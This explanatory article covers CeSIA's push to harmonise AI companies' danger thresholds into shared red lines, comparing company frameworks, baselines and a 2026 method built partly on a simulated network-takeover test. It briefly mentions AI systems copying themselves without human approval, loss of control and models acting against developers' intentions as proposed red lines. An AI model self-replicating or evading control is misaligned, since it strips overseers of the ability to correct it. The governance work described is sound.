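# CeSIA's proposal for common red lines and capability thresholds across AI companies

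## How AI companies came to have different danger thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Since 2023, a dozen companies that build general-purpose AI models have each written and published a policy stating when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection, or too dangerous to release. The policies overlap in the dangers they cover, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they set different thresholds and measure them in different ways. The French Center for AI Safety (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA) wants all of these companies to meet a shared and stricter minimum, as a step towards binding international prohibitions.

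CeSIA is a non-profit organisation in Paris that began in March 2024, by its own account in *Announcing CeSIA*. It teaches university courses on AI safety, tests the software that monitors AI models, and advises French and European officials. It worked early on with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, on how to set quantitative risk thresholds. Co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is its executive director and leads a team of seven, according to *CV Segerie 2026*.

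In a recruitment post from the spring of 2026, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA gave itself eighteen months to build the capacity to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. The title refers to banks that, before the 2008 crash, calibrated their own capital requirements using statistical models they had designed. The first task CeSIA lists is making risk thresholds technically usable. A separate paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), sets out a detailed method for calculating a common minimum. Markov Grey is the only one of its four authors who lists CeSIA as an affiliation.

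### What a safety framework does

The general term for these policies is "safety framework". Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes their "if-then" logic. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

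A company usually starts from a catastrophe and works backwards. Take an attack with a biological weapon. Staff and outside experts ask which steps a would-be attacker could not manage alone, and which of those a model might supply. The answer becomes a capability threshold, for instance the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Then come the tests. Some are question sets. Others are trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference between the two groups is the model's "uplift". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of this kind, tried the model on automating parts of pathogen acquisition, and scored it on a public biology benchmark, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

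If the model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards. These include filters or access limits for users, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who obtained them could use to run a copy. The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. OpenAI's rule has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

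People who write about these policies use several kinds of limit that road law treats separately. A rule that any two-wheeler able to exceed 25 km/h needs plates, insurance and a licensed rider works like a capability threshold, because it requires precautions based on what the machine can do. A limit of one death a year on a given stretch of road is a risk threshold, because it sets how much harm, and how often, is too much. A ban on street racing is a red line, because racing is illegal even for insured drivers.

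Most AI companies have based their danger thresholds on model capabilities. Capabilities are easier to measure than the harm a new model will cause, but they are only a proxy for it, as a vehicle's top speed is for road deaths. Companies and researchers also use the term "red line" in different ways. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined it as a model capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and noted that no definition is generally accepted. The red lines that a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 also covered behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without human approval.

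### From three frameworks to twelve

METR put forward the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered only these three.

Only three companies had made a practice of setting danger thresholds before the Seoul summit, where sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu among the signatories. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the terms, wrote that these would be the thresholds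 at which risks were "deemed by it" (the individual company) to be intolerable. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the thresholds that appeared were the companies' own, because only the companies had a deadline for writing them down, the Paris summit of February 2025.

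Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, still listed six signatories that had not published any, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published narrower, related documents.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the twelve policies, is the best record of where the companies stood. In the December 2025 edition, still current in June 2026, METR found capability thresholds in nine policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The counts in the March 2025 edition were nine, eight and seven, and xAI and NVIDIA account for the change. Cohere's policy had none of the three elements in either edition. The December figures are already out of date because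 they rest on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

They also count only whether an element is present, so a policy with a vague trigger scores the same as one with a precise trigger. The differences are easier to see in what each company covers, which METR tabulated, and in the yardstick each uses to judge how much danger a model adds. The yardsticks below are from 2025 and come from METR and the Frontier Model Forum.

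| Company | Dangers covered | What the model's contribution is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Tools available in 2021 (for biological and chemical weapons) |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) | A world without generative AI |
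| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Existing tools, including other companies' most advanced models |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyber; advanced autonomy | Tools available now, including models with downloadable weights |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyber; automated AI research | Other public research and existing tools |

The baseline in the last column can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. A new model might be slightly better at biology than its competitors. Its contribution would be large compared with the tools of 2021, but close to nothing compared with those competitors. The same test result could therefore put the model over OpenAI's threshold and under Meta's.

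### Why the differences matter

Anterola and colleagues complain that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often check them with internal tests that nobody else can run. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a model has crossed a line, or whether two companies that both claim to have kept their promises have done anything similar. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of its grading of AI companies, that OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at its thresholds.

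The other problem with differing thresholds is competition. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The stricter company treats its model as past the threshold and spends months on security and filters, while its rival has a looser threshold and releases at once. The stricter company loses customers, and the public is not much safer, since anyone intent on misuse can use the rival's model. The stricter company is then under pressure to loosen its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Their remedy is harmonisation, which combines a minimum threshold common to all companies with a shared procedure for measuring it. Any company could still be stricter.

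This is an argument about incentives, and the best support for it comes from the companies. Anthropic, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, describes safety as "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind wrote that its framework protects society effectively only if other developers offer similar protection. Several companies had also built the dependence into their rules, as the Frontier Model Forum found in June 2025:

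- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had verifiably released a model of similar ability without comparable protection. It had to confirm first that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to acknowledge the change publicly.
- Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It promised to argue for regulation in that case.
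- Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to remaining more protective than a laxer competitor. This commitment does restrain them, but only weakly, because the standard they must meet falls whenever the least careful company lowers its own.

Even without such a clause, a company's standards can drift because of the baseline it chooses. The Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, with a marginal one, which counts only what a model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline penalises a company whose competitors ignore it. A marginal baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the threshold is a five-point rise in an attacker's chance of success over the best existing tool. Five successive releases that each added four points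 would never reach it, though together they would raise the attacker's chance of success by twenty points.

### Attempts at convergence before CeSIA's

By May 2025 the companies had made some progress towards a common biological threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reported that the frameworks of the Forum's six members contained slight variations on the same threshold, which is crossed when a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. But nobody had defined "significantly", so each developer used its own judgement, and the Forum conceded that this could make safety benchmarks hard to compare across organisations. Members also used different baselines. They agreed on the need to watch for help to novices, but not fully on help to trained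 biologists. It was also unclear which combination of test results should count as proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

The June report widened the agreement to three kinds of danger: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. It did not solve the baseline problem, but stated that harmonised practice across the industry would help. It suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as stringent as the prevailing level in the industry, and share enough about their safeguards to make that possible. This would keep a company's standards from falling behind those of its peers, but would not help if the prevailing level were too low.

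Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had already proposed involving standards bodies from outside the industry. Pistillo (2025) argued in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, published that January, that the frameworks were too vague and too dissimilar to check against one another. He wanted companies to replace their broad thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous capability. These would be easier to test for than the full capability and would appear earlier, giving warning of it. The Frontier Model Forum could agree a preliminary list, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could turn it into a formal standard, and companies could then adopt that standard by reference.

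Pistillo acknowledged three objections. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and AI capabilities change much faster. Experts may not agree on which skills lead to catastrophe. It might also be simpler for companies to settle what an existing phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" means. He replied that companies could begin with the parts they already agree on and leave the formal standard for later. This addresses the delay better than it addresses possible disagreement among experts, because a list drawn up quickly from partial agreement may omit a skill that could lead to catastrophe.

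In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, surveyed experts outside the companies on whether they wanted common thresholds, and published the results in August 2025. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with six open questions drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took part in the survey.

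Respondents agreed most strongly that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that are internationally harmonised (1.14). They most firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), which was roughly the arrangement under the Seoul commitments. They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels of companies, governments, researchers and the people affected.

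The respondents were much less sure about method. They moderately supported numerical thresholds (0.62), though about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They thought reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking (1.23), and as a group they expressed no strong opinion on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool in the first place, so the questionnaire may have implied that they are. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should derive from risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Anterola and colleagues chose to derive them this way for cyberattacks and biological weapons in July 2026.

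## From the Global Call for AI Red Lines to CeSIA's research agenda, September 2025 to March 2026

On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the 80th United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. CeSIA started the project and ran it with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Segerie and The Future Society's Niki Iliadis were the lead organisers. Ten Nobel laureates signed, as did scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

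The list of signatories on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, who signed as individuals. The organisations include Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which was one of the Seoul signatories that had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

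The text is short and names no specific red line. It lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to the loss of human control over AI, and calls for red lines that build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, "ensuring that all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". Segerie treats this clause as a mandate for harmonisation, and has written that one way to carry it out is to harmonise the thresholds for unacceptable risk in the companies' commitments. The organisers likewise write in the FAQ on the campaign's website that companies' definitions of critical capabilities would need to be "harmonized and strengthened".

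The clause allows that reading, but a signatory could just as well have expected governments to write new thresholds from scratch. The organisers also caution that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views.

The companies' thresholds also differ from the prohibitions the organisers want, which would hold under any circumstances. Even OpenAI's Critical level, which comes closest, halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Merging the thresholds would therefore give governments a common set of conditions, but they would still have to decide which to turn into bans.

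### Habryka's objection and Segerie's reply

In a long exchange with Segerie, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, criticized the absence of red lines. He considers a red line to be a clearly identifiable threshold that triggers drastic regulatory action when crossed, and he thought almost none of the FAQ's examples qualified. One example would prohibit AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, which he thought existing models arguably did already. Another would prohibit mass surveillance with AI, which is already happening. A third concerned models that copy themselves without permission, but models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, and he saw no natural point at which to stop them.

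Habryka then invented bad red lines in the same form, such as a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial part of the population. He hoped most people behind the Call would oppose these, but he could not find anything in the Call that distinguished them from the real examples. He feared that people had signed believing they were supporting very different policies, and that this would lead to conflict later.

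Segerie replied that the organisers had left out specific lines on purpose, because including one would probably have ended the project and the core team was unsure of the wording. He thought some of the versions considered would have done more harm than good. He also denied that the Call was a generic plea for regulation, since it asked for an international agreement, hard prohibitions, enforcement and a date.

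He addressed the lack of a natural threshold by pointing to nuclear power and aerospace, which work to a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. He put that limit at one in 10,000 a year. It could have been ten times higher or lower, he wrote, but it was important to have a threshold. A treaty could state the prohibition, and a technical body could define the tests and update them as the science improved.

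This answers part of the objection. A line can be useful without marking a natural break, as speed limits are. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post for the OECD's AI policy site, Segerie and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe how experts might draw one. The experts would first set one boundary below which behaviour is definitely acceptable and another above which it is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This method suits self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions, better than "power-seeking", since an AI system may gather resources for a harmless task.

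The organisers have also made some examples more concrete. At the launch, the cyberattack example prohibited the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It now specifies, among other things, attacks carried out autonomously from start to finish against hardened targets.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than Segerie made it sound. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people because the public already accepted that much risk in routine living. A limit ten times higher would not have matched the everyday risk that justified his number.

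An arbitrary limit helps only if people can tell whether it is met. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets its limit, partly from the failure rates of its components. But the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought that reliable ways of estimating risk from AI were lacking.

A technical body also cannot settle what the signatories believed they were supporting. Segerie conceded that Habryka might be right about this and that negotiating the red lines could be painful, but he noted that countries had managed to negotiate other treaties.

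### The research agenda

Segerie set out the next steps in a research agenda for red lines, written in the first person and labelled as work done at CeSIA. He wrote it between mid-October 2025 and February 2026, since he mentions a past workshop in New York and an upcoming one in Paris. The projects include choosing between a UN resolution and a smaller coalition of states, drafting treaty language, and forecasting when models will cross each line.

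For harmonisation, researchers would merge the companies' public safety frameworks until they could state that "all major labs already support this minimum red line". This would help in diplomacy, because a government could present the line as something the industry had already accepted. A shared and measurable definition would also make it harder for a company to reinterpret its own rule when its next model came close to breaking it.

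Segerie also proposed a public website to track how close AI models are to dangerous capability thresholds, based on the companies' own evaluations. It would give governments early warning but would be only as reliable as those evaluations, which outsiders often cannot repeat.

The third project is to improve risk modelling, which estimates how a capability would lead to harm and how likely that is. Segerie expects this to show that some companies are considering thresholds that are too high. Civil aviation regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one per billion flight hours, and he would like the risk of human extinction from AI to meet at least that standard. One method he suggests is to set an acceptable level of risk first and derive capability thresholds from it. He takes this method from Leonie Koessler, and Anterola and colleagues later used it.

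He also saw a danger in setting thresholds too low and raising the alarm too soon. OpenAI had been afraid to release GPT-2, and Segerie thought its caution reasonable at the time, but in hindsight banning models at the level of GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake.

### Two thresholds for automated AI research

As a first pair to harmonise, Segerie chose OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research.

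A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can act as a superhuman research scientist or if it speeds up progress enough. To meet the second test, it must bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also hold for "several months".

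Anthropic's threshold at the time, AI R&D-5, used a different unit, "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, on average, between early 2018 and early 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it could cause two years of that growth in a single year. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

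We can compare them by assuming that progress in 2024 ran at the 2018–2024 average. If AI then makes progress *s* times as fast for a year, a model generation takes 20/*s* weeks and effective compute grows by a factor of 35<sup>*s*</sup>.

| Speed-up | Time per model generation | Growth in effective compute over the year | OpenAI's speed test | Anthropic's AI R&D-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | 35 times | Not met | Not crossed |
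| Twofold for a year | 10 weeks | 1,225 times | Not met | Just crossed |
| Threefold for a year | Nearly 7 weeks | About 43,000 times | Not met | Crossed |
| Fivefold for three months, then none | 4 weeks, then 20 | 1,225 times | Met, if three months counts as "several" | Just crossed |

A model that produced a threefold speed-up would be far past Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed test. It might instead qualify under OpenAI's test for a superhuman research scientist, but that test has no numerical threshold.

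The last row shows how the thresholds relate. Three months at five times the normal pace yield 1.25 years of progress, and the other nine months at the normal pace add 0.75, for a total of two years of progress in one year. On speed alone, any model that met OpenAI's test for three months would therefore also cross Anthropic's threshold, which is the stricter of the two.

The baselines may not match in practice. If progress in 2024 was faster than the earlier average, OpenAI's threshold is even higher when measured against Anthropic's baseline. Even for a speed-up lasting all year, Anthropic's threshold would be higher than OpenAI's only if progress in 2024 had run at less than two fifths of the average.

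The units are harder to reconcile. The definition of a generation depends partly on what a company releases as a new model, while effective compute also rises when a company buys more chips. Anthropic could act on a projection, but OpenAI's speed test requires the acceleration to have already happened.

Anthropic then changed its threshold in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one and dropped the formula for effective compute. After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.1 that the wording could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. These can differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

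The consequences of reaching this threshold also differ. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published roadmap, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's rule was to halt development. By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4, so anyone maintaining a merged framework would have had to revisit it several times within months.

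### A minimum that everyone already supports

Two of Segerie's aims conflict here. He can say that all major companies already support a line only if none of them would have to tighten its policy to meet it. Between OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's twofold one, he would have to choose OpenAI's, the laxer threshold. The same holds for the response. If one company promises to halt and another promises to work on its safeguards, the most he can say both have promised is the weaker measure, work on safeguards.

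A researcher could instead combine Anthropic's earlier trigger with OpenAI's halt. The result would be stricter than either company's policy, so neither company would already support it. Yet Segerie wants something stricter, since he describes the companies' red lines as often weak or vague. The organisers of the Call face the same conflict between strictness and agreement among governments, because they recommend red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

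The two aims are compatible if harmonisation comes first and strengthening follows. Even lax common thresholds would bind companies that have none and prevent the others from adopting weaker ones. Better risk models could then justify making the common thresholds stricter. However, the first version may remain in place, particularly in a treaty that many governments have to agree to amend. Leaving technical definitions to an expert body, as Segerie suggests, would make revision easier, provided that governments gave the body power to tighten them.

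Segerie and Russell had instead argued in their OECD post that the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs for its protection, whether or not developers know how to achieve it. On that principle, the companies' existing thresholds are at most a starting point for negotiation.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object to who sets the thresholds. Their paper, published in April 2025, before the Call, is mainly about military AI. They rely on Starr's view that in a democracy the technical expert's role ends with measuring a risk, and society's representatives decide how much of it to accept. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that decision. They add that the companies' frameworks neither justify their safety targets nor define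 words such as "catastrophe".

Segerie agrees with Khlaaf and Myers West about the companies, which he expects to set inadequate thresholds by default. He wants civil society and independent experts to intervene through surveys and workshops. But CeSIA is itself an AI safety organisation, and by Khlaaf and Myers West's reasoning, safety researchers have no better mandate to set thresholds than companies do. In CeSIA's defence, the Call addresses governments, and the agenda suggests citizens' juries as one way of choosing red lines. The objection is strongest against harmonisation, because the first draft would consist of text that companies wrote.

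They also doubt that general capability tests can establish safety, because safety depends on the particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. This argument is strong for a model that selects military targets but less convincing for biological weapons, where the worry is that a publicly available model will help someone do something its developer never intended.

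### The workshops

CeSIA used a series of workshops to try to move from general principles to specific thresholds. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up independently in each: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The organisers are the only source for this claim, and "independently" overstates it, since the workshops were built around a Call whose FAQ already listed most of these subjects. Companies also already agreed on many of these dangers, but not on the thresholds.

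The New York workshop took place on 13 October 2025. *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), the invitation from CeSIA's co-organiser AI Safety Connect, describes a two-hour pilot for at most ten people, with 45 minutes set aside for putting red lines into practice. Participants did not represent their employers, and the Chatham House Rule barred anyone from attributing remarks to them. Segerie writes that the idea of merging the companies' thresholds began to take shape at the workshop.

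On 18 February 2026 CeSIA took part in a workshop in Delhi, alongside India's AI summit. AI Safety Connect (2026) advertised speakers from the Danish and Brazilian foreign ministries, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Singapore's regulator and the European Parliament. Segerie also lists officials from Canada and UNESCO, but he is the only source for this. The Call's organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the summit. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the summit produced no means of enforcement.

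The Paris workshop followed the same month, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In the agenda, Segerie had presented it as a way to propose consensus thresholds. Afterwards he reported a more modest result, a consensus on the political bottlenecks facing red lines, and his is the only account of it.

The London session in March came closest to direct talks with companies about harmonisation. CeSIA organised it with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and Segerie says representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds. His CV is the only source for who attended. FAR.AI's write-up of the wider event, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), covers dozens of talks but not this session. In one talk, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave argued that companies and governments cannot hold each other to account without a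 shared definition of a safe AI system.

Some related work is public. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo with a CeSIA contributor, compares companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a separate meeting in London that included closed-door sessions on red-line thresholds. But CeSIA appears not to have published an agreed threshold or a draft of the merged framework from the four workshops in New York, Delhi, Paris and London.

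## The July 2026 paper: calculating a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues published their method for setting common thresholds on 20 July 2026. Segerie suggested the idea, and Grey coordinated the work, which the team did through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Wilber Sean Anterola of Brown University led the work on cyberattacks, Matthew Ball on biological weapons and Luis Lafuerza on automated AI research. They proposed a test for cyberattacks that an outside body could run today and a formula for automated AI research. They concluded that nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

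### Expected harm

The approach to cyberattacks and biology, and Segerie's suggestion to derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which compared AI with other dangerous industries. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, so they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

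Anterola and colleagues use a six-step procedure to estimate harm from capabilities, taken from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Researchers choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the harm without AI, pick test results that indicate what an AI model can contribute, estimate its uplift, and combine the results. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack with help from four cybersecurity experts.

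For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Analysts calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service and a small fraction of 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

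### What the companies had written

The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from policies dated between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Lower biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
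| OpenAI ("High") | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

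Anthropic listed cyber operations as a danger in version 2.2 of its policy, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 and kept testing its models' cyber skills without committing to act on the results.

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold before reaching Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues think the two are close enough in meaning to merge. They found no counterpart to OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold at either of the other companies, so they did not try to harmonise it.

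### The simulated attack

The proposed cyber floor relies on "The Last Ones", a test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The test simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Under the floor, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models get further when they can use more tokens, so without a fixed limit, different testers would get different results for the same model.

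The network is an easy target because nobody defends it and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that a model that can complete the test can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

No model had finished before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In May, AISI raised both figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, to 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's May result with GPT-5.5's April result, 6 against 2, which makes the gap look wider than it was in either month. Mythos Preview also improved without getting a new name, so a test done at a model's release can soon be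 out of date.

Anterola and colleagues did not want the decision to depend on one noisy result, so they calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true success rates compatible with the observed results, and require its lower end to be above zero. This adds no protection against a single lucky run, because any success at all puts the lower end above zero. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.0025 (this calculation is not in their paper).

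Missing a dangerous model may be a bigger problem than a lucky run, because a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by chance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 60% of ten-attempt tests (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Its developer could then report that it was below the floor, even though an attacker could keep trying until it succeeded. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from such a model. AISI put the cost of a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly USD 85 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 59 attempts would cost about USD 5,000, which any company training such models can afford.

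Three days after the paper, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had completed the attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. With that one success, Kimi K3 would have crossed the floor, but if its true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts would all fail about a third of the time. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, after which no company can monitor users or withdraw the model.

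Four closed models had already completed the attack by then, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. The floor can still show when trailing models reach that level, but it no longer distinguishes among the leaders. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for finding and exploiting flaws in real software and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they don't give a pass mark for either.

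### The sum

The harm calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about USD 500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware against large companies, they start with 50,000 attempts a year and USD 4 million of harm per success. They assume AI increases attempts by 10%, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, the same rate as in the simulated attack. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × USD 4 million, or USD 12 billion. The added harm from all ten kinds of attack totals USD 67.9 billion a year.

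They compare this with USD 1 billion, the property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since 1 ÷ 67.9 is about 0.015, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The next table gives their estimates for each release condition, with a range reflecting uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime.

| Release condition | Added harm per year (USD billion) | Range (USD billion) |
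|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 |
| Public access | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| Internal use | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The permitted exposure ranges from about 7% down to 0.7% because the USD 500 billion baseline could be anything from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. The authors also chose the other inputs, including the factors for each release condition, and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the baseline. They call the figures illustrative and say that nobody should base a release decision on them. The figure for vetted customers is the most fragile because it assumes that vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure from low-skilled attackers.

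The benchmark is harder to defend than the inputs. SB 53 refers to a single incident, while USD 67.9 billion is a year's total, and about 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud that individually do little damage. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses USD 1 billion only as a rough reference. But USD 1 billion is 0.2% of the baseline, so a tool that made cybercriminals very slightly more productive would exceed it.

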